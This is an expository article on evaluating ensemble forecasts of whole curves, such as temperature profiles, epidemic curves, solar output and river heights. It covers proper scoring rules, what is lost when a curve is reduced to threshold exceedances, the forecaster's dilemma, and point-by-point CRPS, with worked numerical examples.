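# Evaluating ensemble forecasts of whole curves

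## Curves as outcomes, ensembles and scores

A probabilistic forecast gives a range of possible outcomes with their probabilities, while a point forecast gives a single outcome. The outcome is often one number, such as tomorrow's highest temperature, but it can also be a whole curve, meaning a quantity that varies with height, time or place. Forecasters commonly express their uncertainty about a curve through an *ensemble*, a set of possible curves called *members*. Once the real curve is observed, they can assess how good the ensemble was, which meteorologists call forecast verification. This is harder for curves than for single numbers because an ensemble can have the right spread of values at every point and still connect those values into curves that never occur.

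### Three outcomes that are curves

A weather balloon carries a sensor package, the radiosonde, that measures air temperature as it climbs. The resulting vertical temperature profile mostly shows air cooling with height, but in layers called inversions the air gets warmer. Inversions suppress vertical mixing, which affects pollution and cloud. Schoenach, Simon and Mayr (2020), in *Postprocessing ensemble forecasts of vertical temperature profiles*, compared balloon profiles from four German stations with the ensemble of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which has one unperturbed model run and 50 perturbed ones. On the morning of 6 December 2016, the balloon at Bergen, in northern Germany, passed through one inversion at the ground and another higher up. In the forecast issued 30 hours ahead, all 51 members had the ground inversion, though its height and strength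 varied. Around the upper inversion, the members differed by as much as 7 degrees, and many had no inversion there.

An epidemic curve shows the number of new cases or hospital admissions over time. *Fixed-time descriptive statistics underestimate extremes of epidemic curve ensembles* (Juul, Græsbøll and colleagues, 2020) uses 500 simulated curves of daily hospital admissions for COVID-19 in Denmark between 5 May and 1 October 2020. The exact parameters of the epidemic were unknown, so the modellers drew a new set for each run, which produced one complete curve. All 500 runs shared a worst-case assumption that Danes would stop social distancing. The spread of the ensemble therefore reflects uncertainty about the parameters given that assumption, and an evaluator would have to take this into account before comparing the curves with what happened.

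Solar power output follows a daily curve shaped by the sun's movement and passing clouds. Golestaneh, Pinson and Gooi (2016), in *Generation and Evaluation of Space-Time Trajectories of Photovoltaic Power*, studied about 800 days of hourly output at three neighbouring Australian sites. Energy researchers call the members of an ensemble of such curves "trajectories" or "scenarios", and grid operators use them in decisions such as unit commitment, the choice of which power stations to start and when. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A Data-driven Dynamic Temporal Correlation Modeling Framework for Renewable Energy Scenario Generation*, note that output in successive hours is strongly correlated in settled weather and weakly correlated in changeable weather.

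Instruments and models give a curve's values only at a finite set of points, the *grid*, so each curve becomes a list of numbers. The solar curve has 24 values. ECMWF's medium-range model has 137 levels, according to ECMWF's *Selection of grid points for vertical profiles*, whereas Leutbecher and Baran (2024), in *Ensemble size dependence of the logarithmic score*, scored profiles on only three or six. The grid limits which features an evaluation can cover. According to *Using ECMWF's new ensemble vertical profiles*, by Sahin, Hewson and colleagues, ECMWF staff designing a public chart of ensemble profiles rejected a coarser set of levels because it would not have shown thin cloud layers beneath inversions.

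### Marginal and joint distributions

An ensemble is in effect a sample from the forecaster's probability distribution, and *Multivariate Forecasting Evaluation* (2019) defines it as a large independent sample. In practice, ensemble sizes vary widely. The Danish ensemble has 500 curves, ECMWF's has 51 members, and WeatherNext 3, a global AI forecast from Google used as a baseline in *Vernier* (2026), has 64.

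The 51 forecast temperatures at one height, taken on their own, approximate the *marginal distribution* at that point. The *joint distribution* covers all points of the curve together. The marginals leave out the *dependence*, which is how values at different points vary with each other. Sklar's theorem splits any joint distribution into its marginals and a function, the copula, that describes the dependence. Dong and colleagues use this split to model the two parts separately. It also means that a forecaster can get one part right and the other wrong.

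Golestaneh and colleagues state that marginal forecasts suffice if and only if the user decides for each hour and each place independently of the others. A householder who wants to know the temperature at noon needs only the marginal forecast for that hour, but an operator who must keep a power station running through the afternoon needs to know whether cloud at two o'clock tends to be followed by cloud at three.

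Summaries of ensembles often discard the dependence without much notice. At each level, ECMWF's profile chart shades the range between the lowest and highest member and the range between the quartiles. *Example Vertical Profile Displays* warns that the shading does not show which temperature and which humidity belong to the same member. The edge of a shaded band is also not the profile of any single member, and it may follow a different member at each level.

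Juul and colleagues show how summarising an ensemble day by day can mislead, using a fictional island whose epidemiologists know everything about a virus except when it will arrive. Their simulated epidemics all have the same shape and differ only in timing, and every one peaks above 4,000 cases. The epidemiologists summarise the ensemble day by day, and the islanders prepare for a peak of 2,000 to 3,000, because on any given day most of the curves are away from their peaks. Daily summaries of the real Danish ensemble had the same defect in milder form. In 67% of its members the peak lay above the 75th percentile for that day, and under two more favourable assumptions about distancing the figures were 54% and 38%. Only a quarter of members exceed that percentile on a fixed day, but peaks exceed it more often because each is the highest point of its curve.

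Making a forecast can cause the same loss, as the temperature profiles show. Schoenach and colleagues first corrected the ensemble's errors at each level separately. The corrected members ran parallel and lost their sharp inversions, because the correction worked from the ensemble mean and the members had placed their inversions at different heights. The researchers then rearranged the corrected temperatures at each level into the rank order of the original members. This restored the shape of the profiles, although one variant of the method still erased the upper inversion from some members.

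Checking dependence has become more important with machine-learning forecasts, because developers often train them on a score computed point by point. In *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals*, Alet, Price and colleagues (2025) trained a global weather model at Google DeepMind on marginals alone and found realistic joint structure in most of the cases they examined. They credit the network's design, in which 32 random numbers affect the whole global field at once. In *STIPP* (2026), which covers the French Alps and their surroundings, a model trained point by point produced very smooth, neatly ordered precipitation curves for Zermatt that looked more like a stack of percentiles than courses the weather could take. Good marginals therefore don't guarantee realistic dependence, and the evaluator has to check it directly.

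### Two forecasts with the same marginals

A small example isolates the difficulty. A curve has four grid points. Forecast A and forecast B each consist of two equally likely members.

| | Point 1 | Point 2 | Point 3 | Point 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast A, one member | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Forecast A, other member | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Forecast B, one member | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| Forecast B, other member | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
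| Outcome | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A and B both give the values 1 and −1 a probability of one half at every point, so all four marginal distributions are the same. But no curve is possible under both joint distributions, because neighbouring points always have the same sign under A and opposite signs under B.

Suppose the numbers are departures from normal solar output in four successive periods of a day. An operator who trusts A prepares for a surplus or shortfall of 4 over the day. An operator who trusts B expects the surpluses and shortfalls to cancel exactly, and plans for normal total output.

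The outcome coincides with one of A's members and matches each of B's members at only two of the four points. A single outcome does not prove that A is the better forecast in the long run, but the pair is a clean test of scoring methods because any difference between A's and B's scores comes entirely from dependence.

### Proper scores

A score is a number that an evaluator attaches to a forecast once the outcome is in. Throughout, it is a penalty, so lower is better; part of the literature uses the opposite sign. Write S(P, y) for the penalty when the forecast is the distribution P and the outcome is y, and S(P, Q) for the average penalty when outcomes come from the distribution Q. In the definition that Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) give in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, a score is *proper* if

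S(Q, Q) ≤ S(P, Q) for all P and Q,

and *strictly proper* if the two sides are equal only when P = Q. Under a proper score, no forecast does better on average than the true distribution. Under a strictly proper one, every other forecast does worse.

The simplest case is a yes/no event, say an inversion forming overnight. The *Brier score* is (p − y)², where p is the forecast probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The meteorologist Glenn Brier devised it in 1950 as a score that a dishonest forecaster could not play. If the true probability is q, the average penalty works out as

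q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The term q(1 − q) does not depend on the forecast p, and (p − q)² is zero only when p = q, so the Brier score is strictly proper. When q = 0.7, the expected penalty is 0.21 for an honest forecast of 0.7, 0.25 for a forecast of 0.9, and 0.30 for a forecast of 1.

If the penalty is the distance between p and y instead of its square, the honest forecast no longer has the lowest average penalty. At q = 0.7 the average penalty is 0.7 − 0.4p, which is 0.42 for the honest forecast of 0.7 but only 0.30 for a falsely certain forecast of 1. A forecaster trying to minimize this penalty would learn to exaggerate.

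A score may also be proper without being strictly proper. One example is the squared error between the forecast mean and the outcome. The true distribution attains the lowest average score, but so does every other distribution with the same mean. Forecasts A and B both have mean 0 at all four points, so they always get the same score.

Propriety concerns averages, so the wrong forecast can easily win on a single occasion. If the inversion does form, the forecaster who gave it probability 1 gets a penalty of 0 and the honest forecaster gets 0.09. Evaluators therefore compare average scores over many forecasts. Even then, a proper score guarantees the best average only for the true distribution, which no real forecaster has. Waghmare and Ziegel point out that different proper scores can rank two imperfect forecasts differently, however much data there is.

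### Calibration, sharpness and skill

A score reduces forecast performance to one number, and evaluators usually want to know what produced it. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, distinguish calibration from sharpness. *Calibration* is the statistical agreement between forecasts and outcomes. Events with a forecast probability of 30% should happen about 30% of the time, and more generally the outcomes should look like draws from the forecasts. *Sharpness* is how concentrated the forecast distributions are, regardless of the outcomes. Gneiting and colleagues propose making forecasts as sharp as possible subject to calibration.

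Gneiting and colleagues motivate the aim with a simulation. Each day they draw a number μ from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, then draw the outcome from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance 1. An ideal forecaster knows μ and issues the distribution the outcome is drawn from. A climatological forecaster ignores μ and always issues the long-run distribution of outcomes, which is normal with mean 0 and variance 2. They simulated 10,000 days and recorded the probability each forecast gave to values no larger than the outcome. If the forecasts are calibrated, these probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The spread was even for both forecasters, and very nearly even for two others whose individual forecasts were deliberately faulty.

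This common check of calibration therefore could not identify the ideal forecaster. Sharpness distinguishes the ideal forecaster from the climatological one, because the central 90% of the forecast distribution is about 3.3 units wide for the former and 4.7 for the latter. But sharpness is a merit only if the forecast is also calibrated. In the German profiles, the raw ensemble was slightly sharper than the corrected one, but the observed temperature fell outside the raw ensemble's range too often.

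Evaluators often report results as a *skill score*, the fraction by which a forecast improves on the average score of a reference forecast:

skill = 1 − (average score of the forecast) / (average score of the reference).

A skill score of 0 means no improvement over the reference, and a negative score means the reference was better. The usual reference is climatology, a forecast built from past records of the same quantity. In the simulation just described, the ideal forecaster's skill against climatology is about 29% under the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), a strictly proper score for single numbers. No forecaster could do better, because half of the outcome's variance is unpredictable even for someone who knows μ. A skill score therefore depends on how predictable the quantity is as well as on the forecaster.

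A skill score depends just as much on the reference. Schoenach and colleagues' best level-by-level correction lowered the average CRPS from 0.768 to 0.744, a skill of about 3% relative to the uncorrected ensemble. The figure would have been different relative to climatology. *Leveraging deterministic weather forecasts for in-situ probabilistic temperature predictions via deep learning* (2024) measures what additional ensemble members contribute, so its reference is a forecast built from one member. That is a sensible choice for the question, but the resulting percentages are not comparable with skill against climatology.

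### What the evaluator has to choose

The evaluator must first decide whether to assess the whole curve, one feature such as the height of the peak, or the values at separate points. *OCELOT* (2026), for instance, compares an AI model's temperature forecasts with a year of radiosonde data level by level and finds average errors between about −1.3 and +1.0 degrees. These averages can show that a model runs too cold at some height, but not whether individual forecast profiles had their inversions in the right place.

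The score should fit the target. The CRPS is a common choice for a single number, and its extension, the energy score, for a whole curve, but a strictly proper score may still respond only weakly to the errors that matter to the user. Diagnostics such as rank histograms, which count where the outcome falls among the members, help to explain why a forecast scores badly, but they can favour a different forecast from the score. Besher, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Point Forecasts*, tested a range of forecasting methods and found that calibration, sharpness and accuracy can each favour a different model. The reference forecast enters the calculation last but is best chosen beforehand, since a weak enough reference will make almost any forecast look skilful.

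## What is lost when a curve is reduced to threshold exceedances

Evaluators often replace a curve with a question about a threshold, such as whether a river will pass its flood level or whether hospital admissions will exceed the number of beds. The answer is easy to check, and the Brier score applies to it directly. But many different curves give the same answer, so a forecast can be badly wrong about the curve and still get a perfect score.

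### Crossing, counting and timing

Applying a threshold to a curve gives a yes/no value at each grid point for whether the curve is above the threshold there. Evaluators usually reduce these values to a single quantity. The *crossing event* is whether the curve exceeds the threshold anywhere, or equivalently whether its maximum does. The *count* is the number of grid points above the threshold. Pic, Dombry and colleagues (2024), in *Proper Scoring Rules for Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts based on Aggregation and Transformation*, divide the count by the total number of grid points and call the result the fraction of threshold exceedances. The *first crossing* is the first grid point at which the curve exceeds the threshold, or "never" if it doesn't.

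A grid of four points allows 16 rows of yes and no. The crossing event has two possible values, while the count and the first crossing have five each. The count and the first crossing each determine whether the curve crossed at all, but neither determines the other, since a count of two is compatible with a first crossing at point 1, 2 or 3. Neither the full row nor any of these summaries shows how far above the threshold the curve went. A river that peaks a centimetre over its flood level and one that peaks three metres over it can produce identical rows.

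Suppose the threshold is 0, the outcome is (1, 1, −1, −1), and a forecaster is certain of (−1, −1, 1, 1). The forecast is wrong at every point, yet it correctly predicts that the curve will cross the threshold somewhere and that two points will be above it. It does get the first crossing wrong, putting it at point 3 instead of point 1. But a forecaster certain of (1, −1, 1, −1) would get the crossing event, the count and the first crossing right and still be wrong at points 2 and 3.

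The choice of reduction changes how the two forecasts from the earlier example compare. Under forecast A, the four values are either all 1 or all −1. Under forecast B, their signs alternate. The outcome is 1 at every point. The table shows the penalties for both forecasts with the threshold at 0, along with their average penalties if A is the true distribution, in which case the outcome is −1 at every point half of the time.

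| Quantity scored | A, this outcome | B, this outcome | A, average if A is true | B, average if A is true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exceedance at each point separately (Brier score) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Crossing event (Brier score) | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Count (CRPS) | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| First crossing, with "never" as point 5 (CRPS) | 1 | 0.25 | 1 | 1.75 |

Although the outcome is one of A's members, B gets the lower penalty for both the crossing event and the first crossing. B gave probability 1 to the curve rising above 0 somewhere, and it did. A gets the lower average penalty over many outcomes drawn from A, as a proper score requires. Scoring the exceedances one point at a time always gives A and B the same score, because their marginals are the same.

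### Proper for the reduced outcome, not strictly proper for the curve

Reducing the outcome does not make a proper score improper. Let T be any rule that turns a curve into a simpler quantity, and let S be a proper score for that quantity. Pic and colleagues prove that the score

S_T(F, y) = S(T(F), T(y))

is then proper for the curve, where T(F) is the distribution that the forecast F implies for the simpler quantity. The reason is short. The average penalty depends on the forecast only through T(F), and S gives the lowest average when T(F) is the true distribution of that quantity. A forecaster who issues the true distribution of the whole curve automatically gets T(F) right, so no other forecast can do better on average.

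However, any wrong forecast of the curve that implies the right distribution for the simpler quantity reaches the same minimum expected score. Pic and colleagues show that the new score is strictly proper if S is strictly proper and T is injective, meaning that different curves always give different values of T(y). No threshold reduction is injective. The Brier score, for example, is strictly proper for the event "above 20 degrees" but only proper for temperature, because it does not depend on how the forecast spreads probability within the range above 20 or within the range below it.

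Using several reductions together loses less information, but still loses some. Pic and colleagues recommend adding up scores for several simple features, since a weighted sum of proper scores is also proper and each term gives the evaluator specific information. For example, at a threshold of 0, the curves (1, 1, −1, −1) and (9, 2, −5, −1) have the same crossing event, count, first crossing and individual exceedances, so no combination of those scores can distinguish them.

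### Scoring the time of the first crossing

Timing is especially important to a flood warning service, so the first crossing of a flood level is a natural summary of a river forecast. In *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring*, Taggart, Loveday and Louis (2026) of the Australian Bureau of Meteorology compare two ensembles for eight places in an Australian river catchment. Each member is an hourly curve of river height over the next 168 hours, from which they extract the first hour at which the river exceeds the minor, moderate or major flood level.

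At more than 81% of the 665 times when the bureau issued a forecast, the river did not pass the minor flood level within the 168 hours. Taggart and colleagues therefore set every later or missing crossing time to 168 hours, for both the ensemble members and the observation, and then compute the CRPS. This score is strictly proper for the forecast distribution of crossing times up to that horizon. A 12-member ensemble averaged 3.29 hours for the minor level, better than the 3.74 hours of a 32-member ensemble, and it also scored better at the two higher levels.

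These averages are low partly because a forecast with no crossing gets a penalty of zero whenever the river stays below the level. They also leave out the flood's height and duration, so a curve that just touches the level at hour 30 counts the same as one that passes far above it at that hour. Taggart and colleagues prove that no score computed from crossing times cut off at hour 168 can reliably reward an honest forecast of the mean crossing time, because two distributions can agree up to that hour and still have different means. Medians and other quantiles do not have this problem.

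Research on AI progress also summarises a curve by one crossing point. METR, a research non-profit, estimates how likely an AI system is to complete software tasks of different lengths, measured by the time a human professional needs. The probability falls as tasks get longer, and the system's 50% time horizon is the length at which it reaches one half. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the curves to METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They score the whole success curve with the Brier score and the logarithmic score, which penalises a run by the negative logarithm of the probability given to its result. They also score the crossing points at success rates of 50% and 80%, penalising failures on tasks shorter than the horizon and successes on longer ones. The new curves score better than the baseline on both the whole curve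 and the crossing points. They also show that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI systems, so the success curve is nearly flat in that range and a small rise in it moves the crossing point a long way. A jump in time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, but because both are tenfold, the difference can't be seen from the crossing points alone.

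### The loss at a single point

Fisher information makes it possible to put a number on the loss. It measures how precisely observations pin down an unknown quantity: if each observation carries information I, the best estimate from n observations has a variance of about 1/(nI). An observation from a normal distribution with variance 1 carries information 1 about the mean. Suppose an evaluator keeps only whether the value exceeds a threshold t standard deviations from the mean. A small shift in the mean changes the probability of exceedance at the rate φ(t), the height of the normal density at t. The yes/no outcome has variance Φ(t)(1 − Φ(t)), where Φ(t) is the probability of a value below t. Squaring the rate and dividing by the variance gives the share of information that survives:

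φ(t)² / (Φ(t)(1 − Φ(t))).

*Mean Estimation from Adaptive One-bit Measurements* (2017) derives this formula and shows that its maximum value is 2/π, or about 64%, reached when the threshold equals the mean.

| Distance of threshold from the mean | Share of information about the mean | Yes/no outcomes needed to match 100 full observations |
|---|---|---|
| 0 standard deviations | 64% | 157 |
| 1 standard deviation | 44% | 228 |
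| 2 standard deviations | 13% | 763 |
| 3 standard deviations | 1.5% | about 6,900 |

Warning levels are usually so extreme that they are rarely exceeded. An evaluator who scores only whether such a level was exceeded may need years of forecasts to learn what they could learn about the mean from a few months of full temperatures.

The loss is worse for the width of the distribution. *Scattering Measures and Information Geometry* (2026) shows that a threshold at the mean keeps 64% of the information about location and none about width, because half of all outcomes lie above the mean however widely they spread. Two forecasts with mean 0 and variances 1 and 9 both give probability one half to a value above 0, so both get a Brier score of 0.25 whatever happens. If the outcomes come from the distribution with variance 1, the expected CRPS is 0.56 for the correct forecast and 0.83 for the forecast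 that is three times too wide.

Moving the threshold away from the mean restores some information about the width, but a single probability cannot determine both the mean and the standard deviation. A normal forecast with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 gives a 2.3% chance of exceeding 2, and so does one with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5. Both get the same Brier score at 2, although their most likely values differ by 1.

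Adding thresholds recovers most of the information lost by using only one. *On the Information Obtainable from Comparative Judgments* studies a similar problem, in which people answer on a scale with a limited number of categories, and proves that the share of information retained about the mean approaches 100% as the categories become finer. Its formula gives 88% for thresholds at −1, 0 and 1 standard deviations, and 92% after adding thresholds at −2 and 2. The CRPS is the limiting case, the Brier score integrated over all thresholds.

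Using many points on a curve reduces the loss less than using many thresholds. Temperatures at neighbouring heights usually lie on the same side of a threshold, so knowing whether the second exceeds it adds little to knowing whether the first does. The loss also depends on the level of the quantity. *Understanding the effects of dichotomization of continuous outcomes on geostatistical inference* (2020) examines the loss for spatially dependent health data and finds that it varies with how common the disease is.

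### An experiment with displaced events

Skok and Pic (2026), in *A Dataset of One-Dimensional Idealized Probabilistic Fields*, built artificial forecasts whose faults are known exactly. The dataset has 31 situations, each on a grid of 101 points. Twenty give a probability distribution for the value at each point, and eleven are single curves that can serve as the observation. The distributions are marginal, so the researchers add dependence between points when they need whole ensemble members.

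In the location experiment, the observed curve is flat at 50 except for a smooth bump that peaks at 70 at point 25. One forecast has the same bump in the same place, with a standard deviation of 10 around it. Two others have the bump too far to the right, one by 25 points and the other by 50. A fourth has a dip instead of a bump, also 50 points too far to the right. The remaining two have a flat mean of 50 with greater uncertainty over part of the curve, one where the bump occurred and the other 25 points away.

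Skok and Pic apply several scores, including the fraction skill score, a standard way of judging rainfall maps. In a neighbourhood around each point, here 10 points wide, it compares the fraction of the forecast above the threshold with the fraction of the observation above it. A score of 1 is perfect and 0 is the worst possible. The other columns are penalties, so lower is better. The mean squared error and the CRPS are averages over the 101 points, while the energy score treats the curve as a single object.

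| Forecast | Mean squared error | Average CRPS | Energy score | Fraction skill score, threshold 45 | Fraction skill score, threshold 55 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bump in the right place | 0.19 | 2.34 | 25.19 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Bump 25 points off | 109.52 | 5.96 | 82.44 | 1.00 | 0.27 |
| Bump 50 points off | 135.01 | 6.78 | 91.86 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Dip 50 points off | 135.21 | 6.79 | 80.37 | 0.80 | 0.00 |
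| No bump, extra uncertainty in the right place | 65.07 | 4.27 | 57.81 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| No bump, extra uncertainty 25 points off | 65.07 | 4.92 | 62.80 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

At threshold 45, five of the six forecasts get a perfect score, although their mean squared errors range from 0.19 to 135. The observed curve and the means of these five forecasts never fall below 50, so every point is above the threshold in both. At threshold 55, four forecasts get an equally bad score of 0.00, whether they predict a bump in the wrong place, a dip or no bump at all. The observed curve is above 55 within about 16 points of its peak, and none of the four forecasts has a mean above 55 there.

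Part of this loss comes from averaging rather than from the threshold. Skok and Pic apply the threshold to the ensemble mean, which discards the forecast probabilities before the comparison. At the peak of the observed bump, the forecast with extra uncertainty in the right place gives a 40% chance of a value above 55, against 32% for the one with its extra uncertainty elsewhere. The Brier score for this exceedance would be 0.36 for the better placed forecast and 0.47 for the other. Under Skok and Pic's method both get 0.00, because both have a mean of 50. The mean squared error is 65.07 for both for the same reason. The average CRPS distinguishes them because it uses the full distribution at each point.

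Using a threshold is occasionally an advantage. The mean squared error and the average CRPS are almost the same for the displaced bump and the displaced dip, but the fraction skill score at threshold 45 distinguishes them, because only the dip takes the forecast mean below 45. A different threshold can also be badly misleading. In another of Skok and Pic's experiments, one forecast is a step, high at the left end of the curve and low at the right. Its mean squared error of 362 is the worst of the three forecasts compared, yet its fraction skill score at threshold 55 is 0.91, because the high part of the step happens to cover the place where the bump was. The other two forecasts score 0.00.

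### When the threshold is the right target

Threshold exceedances can still be useful despite the lost information, because evaluators often want to know whether a forecast supports a particular decision rather than how good the whole distribution is. *Dichotomisation using a distributional approach when the outcome is skewed* describes why doctors keep using cut-offs although they know the statistical drawbacks. They use a cut-off to decide whether to prescribe a drug for high blood pressure, and the proportion of babies born under 2,500 grams means more to them than a difference in average birthweight. The paper proposes estimating the mean and spread from the full measurements and then calculating the proportion beyond the cut-off. Forecasters can do much the same by issuing the full distribution and deriving the exceedance probability from it.

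Richardson's *Evaluation of ensemble forecasts* gives the standard decision-based argument for scoring forecasts at a threshold. A user can pay a cost C to protect against the weather exceeding the threshold, or risk a loss L if it does. The expected loss without protection is L times the probability of exceedance, so the user should protect when that probability is above C/L. If protection costs 20 and the damage would be 100, the user should protect at any probability above 20%. Such a user needs only an accurate exceedance probability from the forecast, so the Brier score at that threshold is a fitting choice. Richardson adds that the Brier skill score equals the average value of the forecasts to users whose ratios C/L are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

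Warnings often depend on several points of a curve at once. Pic and colleagues cite the Swiss weather service, whose heat warnings depend on the daily mean temperature exceeding a level on three consecutive days. The probability of this event depends on the joint distribution of the three temperatures. In the four-point example, the probability that all four values exceed 0 is one half under A and zero under B. The evaluator should therefore check whether the warning event occurs in each ensemble member and score the resulting probability.

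There is also an argument for counting exceedances over a stretch of the curve. A forecast that puts the right event in slightly the wrong place gets one penalty where it predicted the event and another where the event occurred, which meteorologists call the double penalty. Skok and Pic moved the forecast bump step by step away from the observed one and found that, after a displacement of about 15 points, it did no better than a forecast with no bump on the mean squared error, the average CRPS or the energy score. A user who needs to know that a storm will come through the region, and can tolerate an error of a few kilometres or hours, would prefer the displaced forecast. A count over a large enough neighbourhood avoids the double penalty but ignores where inside the neighbourhood the event took place.

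Evaluating threshold exceedances requires knowing which threshold the user cares about, because the ranking of forecasts can change with the threshold. Pic and colleagues simulated a forecast with a biased mean, two with the wrong spread and one with the wrong shape, and chose the size of each error so that the four had similar average CRPS. The forecast with too much spread was the best of the four at a threshold of 0.5, but the biased forecast was the best at a threshold of 1. An evaluator who picked the threshold after seeing these results could have supported either forecast.

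Bradley and Schwartz (2011), in *Summary verification measures and their interpretation for ensemble forecasts*, propose treating forecast quality as a continuous function of the threshold. The evaluator plots the Brier skill score at every threshold to see whether the forecast does well for ordinary values, extremes or both. Bradley and Schwartz interpret skill measured by the CRPS as a weighted average of this function. By the definition of skill, each threshold's weight is proportional to the reference forecast's Brier score there. With climatology as the reference, thresholds in the middle of the distribution count most and a rarely exceeded flood level counts very little. A forecast can therefore have a respectable overall skill score and no skill at the level that triggers a warning.

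Such plots also show why two reasonable evaluations can disagree. Taggart and colleagues simulated the time until a product fails. One forecaster had a lot of information but systematically predicted failures too late, while another had less information but used it correctly. The first had the lower Brier score for thresholds up to about 6.5 months, and the second for thresholds beyond 7 months. A customer deciding about a six-month guarantee should therefore rely on the first forecaster, and one deciding about a year-long guarantee on the second.

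### Emphasising a range without a cut

An evaluator who cares most about high values does not have to reduce them to a yes or no. The threshold-weighted CRPS gives each threshold z a weight w(z) before adding up the Brier scores:

twCRPS(F, y) = ∫ w(z) (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz.

Here F(z) is the forecast probability of a value no larger than z, and 1{y ≤ z} is 1 if the outcome y is no larger than z and 0 otherwise. If w is 1 everywhere, the score is the ordinary CRPS. If w is 1 above a level r and 0 below it, the score equals the ordinary CRPS computed after replacing any ensemble member or outcome below r with r. For an ensemble of curves, the evaluator can compute this score at each grid point and average the results. Taggart and colleagues' flood score reverses these weights, with weight 1 up to hour 168 and 0 after it.

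Suppose the threshold r is 10 and the outcome is 13. One forecaster is certain of 12 and another of 18. Both were right that the value would exceed 10, so both have a Brier score of 0, but their threshold-weighted scores are 1 and 5. The weighted score also changes less abruptly near the threshold. If the forecast is 9.9 and the outcome is 10.1, the Brier score is 1, its maximum, while the weighted score is 0.1.

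The weighted score is proper, but with a weight of 0 below r it is not strictly proper. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) points out that the score cannot separate forecasts that differ only below r. It suggests a weight that rises smoothly around r, such as the cumulative normal distribution centred there. That weight is positive everywhere, so every part of the distribution affects the score.

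Weighting a score toward part of the range does not necessarily make a comparison of forecasts more sensitive. Lerch and colleagues simulated normally distributed outcomes and checked whether tests based on each score could distinguish the correct forecast from one with heavier tails. Tests based on tail-weighted scores were generally no better than tests based on unweighted ones. The good reason to weight a score is that the user's decisions depend on a certain range of values.

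### Scoring only the cases with an extreme outcome

Lerch and colleagues show that applying an ordinary score only to the cases where something extreme happened rewards forecasters who always predict disaster. Journalists evaluate forecasts this way informally when they ask, after a storm or a financial crisis, who had predicted it.

Lerch and colleagues use a simulation similar to that of Gneiting and colleagues. The outcomes have variance 2/3 around a varying mean, and mean 0 and variance 1 overall. The perfect forecaster knows the varying mean, and the unconditional forecaster always issues the long-run distribution. Lerch and colleagues add an extremist, who knows the varying mean but adds 2.5 to it. The table gives average scores over 10,000 cases, where extreme cases are outcomes above 1.64, the top 5%.

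| Forecaster | CRPS, all cases | CRPS, only outcomes above 1.64 | Threshold-weighted CRPS above 1.64, all cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.46 | 0.96 | 0.018 |
| Unconditional | 0.57 | 1.48 | 0.019 |
| Extremist | 2.05 | 0.79 | 0.575 |

The extremist is by far the worst forecaster over all cases but the best when only extreme outcomes are considered. The threshold-weighted CRPS ranks the perfect forecaster first again because it includes the extremist's false alarms. It barely separates the perfect forecaster from the unconditional one, which again shows that a distant threshold reveals little about the forecasts.

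Selecting cases by outcome makes a proper score improper. Lerch and colleagues explain that, if the evaluator multiplies a proper score by a weight that depends on the outcome, forecasters do best by issuing the true distribution multiplied by the same weight and rescaled. When only outcomes above 1.64 count, a forecaster does best by giving no probability to anything below 1.64, even on days when an extreme is very unlikely. They call this conflict between honesty and a good score the forecaster's dilemma. The dilemma is most severe when the outcome is hard to predict. When the perfect forecaster's distribution is narrow enough, that forecaster also gets the best score on the extreme cases.

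Taggart and colleagues found the same effect with event times. They scored forecasts of simulated product failure times after four months, using only the 21% of products that had already failed. A forecaster who consistently predicted failure too early had a better average CRPS (0.24) than a forecaster with the same information and the correct distribution (0.32).

The same problem arises when evaluators of curves look only at mornings with an observed inversion, or only at epidemics that overwhelmed the hospitals. This favours an ensemble that puts a sharp inversion or a high peak in every member. Lerch and colleagues note that selecting cases by the forecast is harmless, so an evaluator can examine the mornings when most members had an inversion and check how often the balloon measured one.

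## Scoring a curve point by point

The most common way to score an ensemble of curves is to compute the CRPS at each grid point and average the results. The average is a proper score, and an evaluator can adapt it to the curve by weighting or rescaling the points. But two forecasts with the same marginal distributions always get the same score.

### Three forms of the CRPS

With equal weight on every threshold, the threshold-weighted score from the previous section becomes the ordinary CRPS:

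CRPS(F, y) = ∫ (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz.

At each threshold z, the integrand is the Brier score for the event that the value is no larger than z. If the true distribution is G, the expected Brier score exceeds its minimum by (F(z) − G(z))². The expected CRPS therefore exceeds its minimum by the integral of this quantity over z, which is zero only if F and G are the same. So the CRPS is strictly proper for forecasts of a single number, provided the distributions have finite means.

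The second form uses distances. The distance between two numbers a and b is the length of the range of thresholds that lie between them, so |a − b| is the integral of (1{a ≤ z} − 1{b ≤ z})². Let X and X′ be independent draws from F. Averaging over the draws gives

E|X − y| = ∫ (F(z) + 1{y ≤ z} − 2F(z)1{y ≤ z}) dz,

E|X − X′| = ∫ (2F(z) − 2F(z)²) dz.

Subtracting half of the second line from the first leaves exactly the square in the definition, so

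CRPS(F, y) = E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X′|.

For an ensemble, the CRPS is the mean distance from the members to the outcome minus half the mean distance between members. With a single member, it is the absolute error. Without the second term, a forecaster would do best by putting all the probability on the median. The second term does not reward an excessively wide ensemble, a concern that ECMWF's *A Hydrologist's Guide to the CRPS* (2025) addresses. If two members lie a distance s on either side of the outcome, the score is s − s/2 = s/2, so widening the ensemble further increases the penalty.

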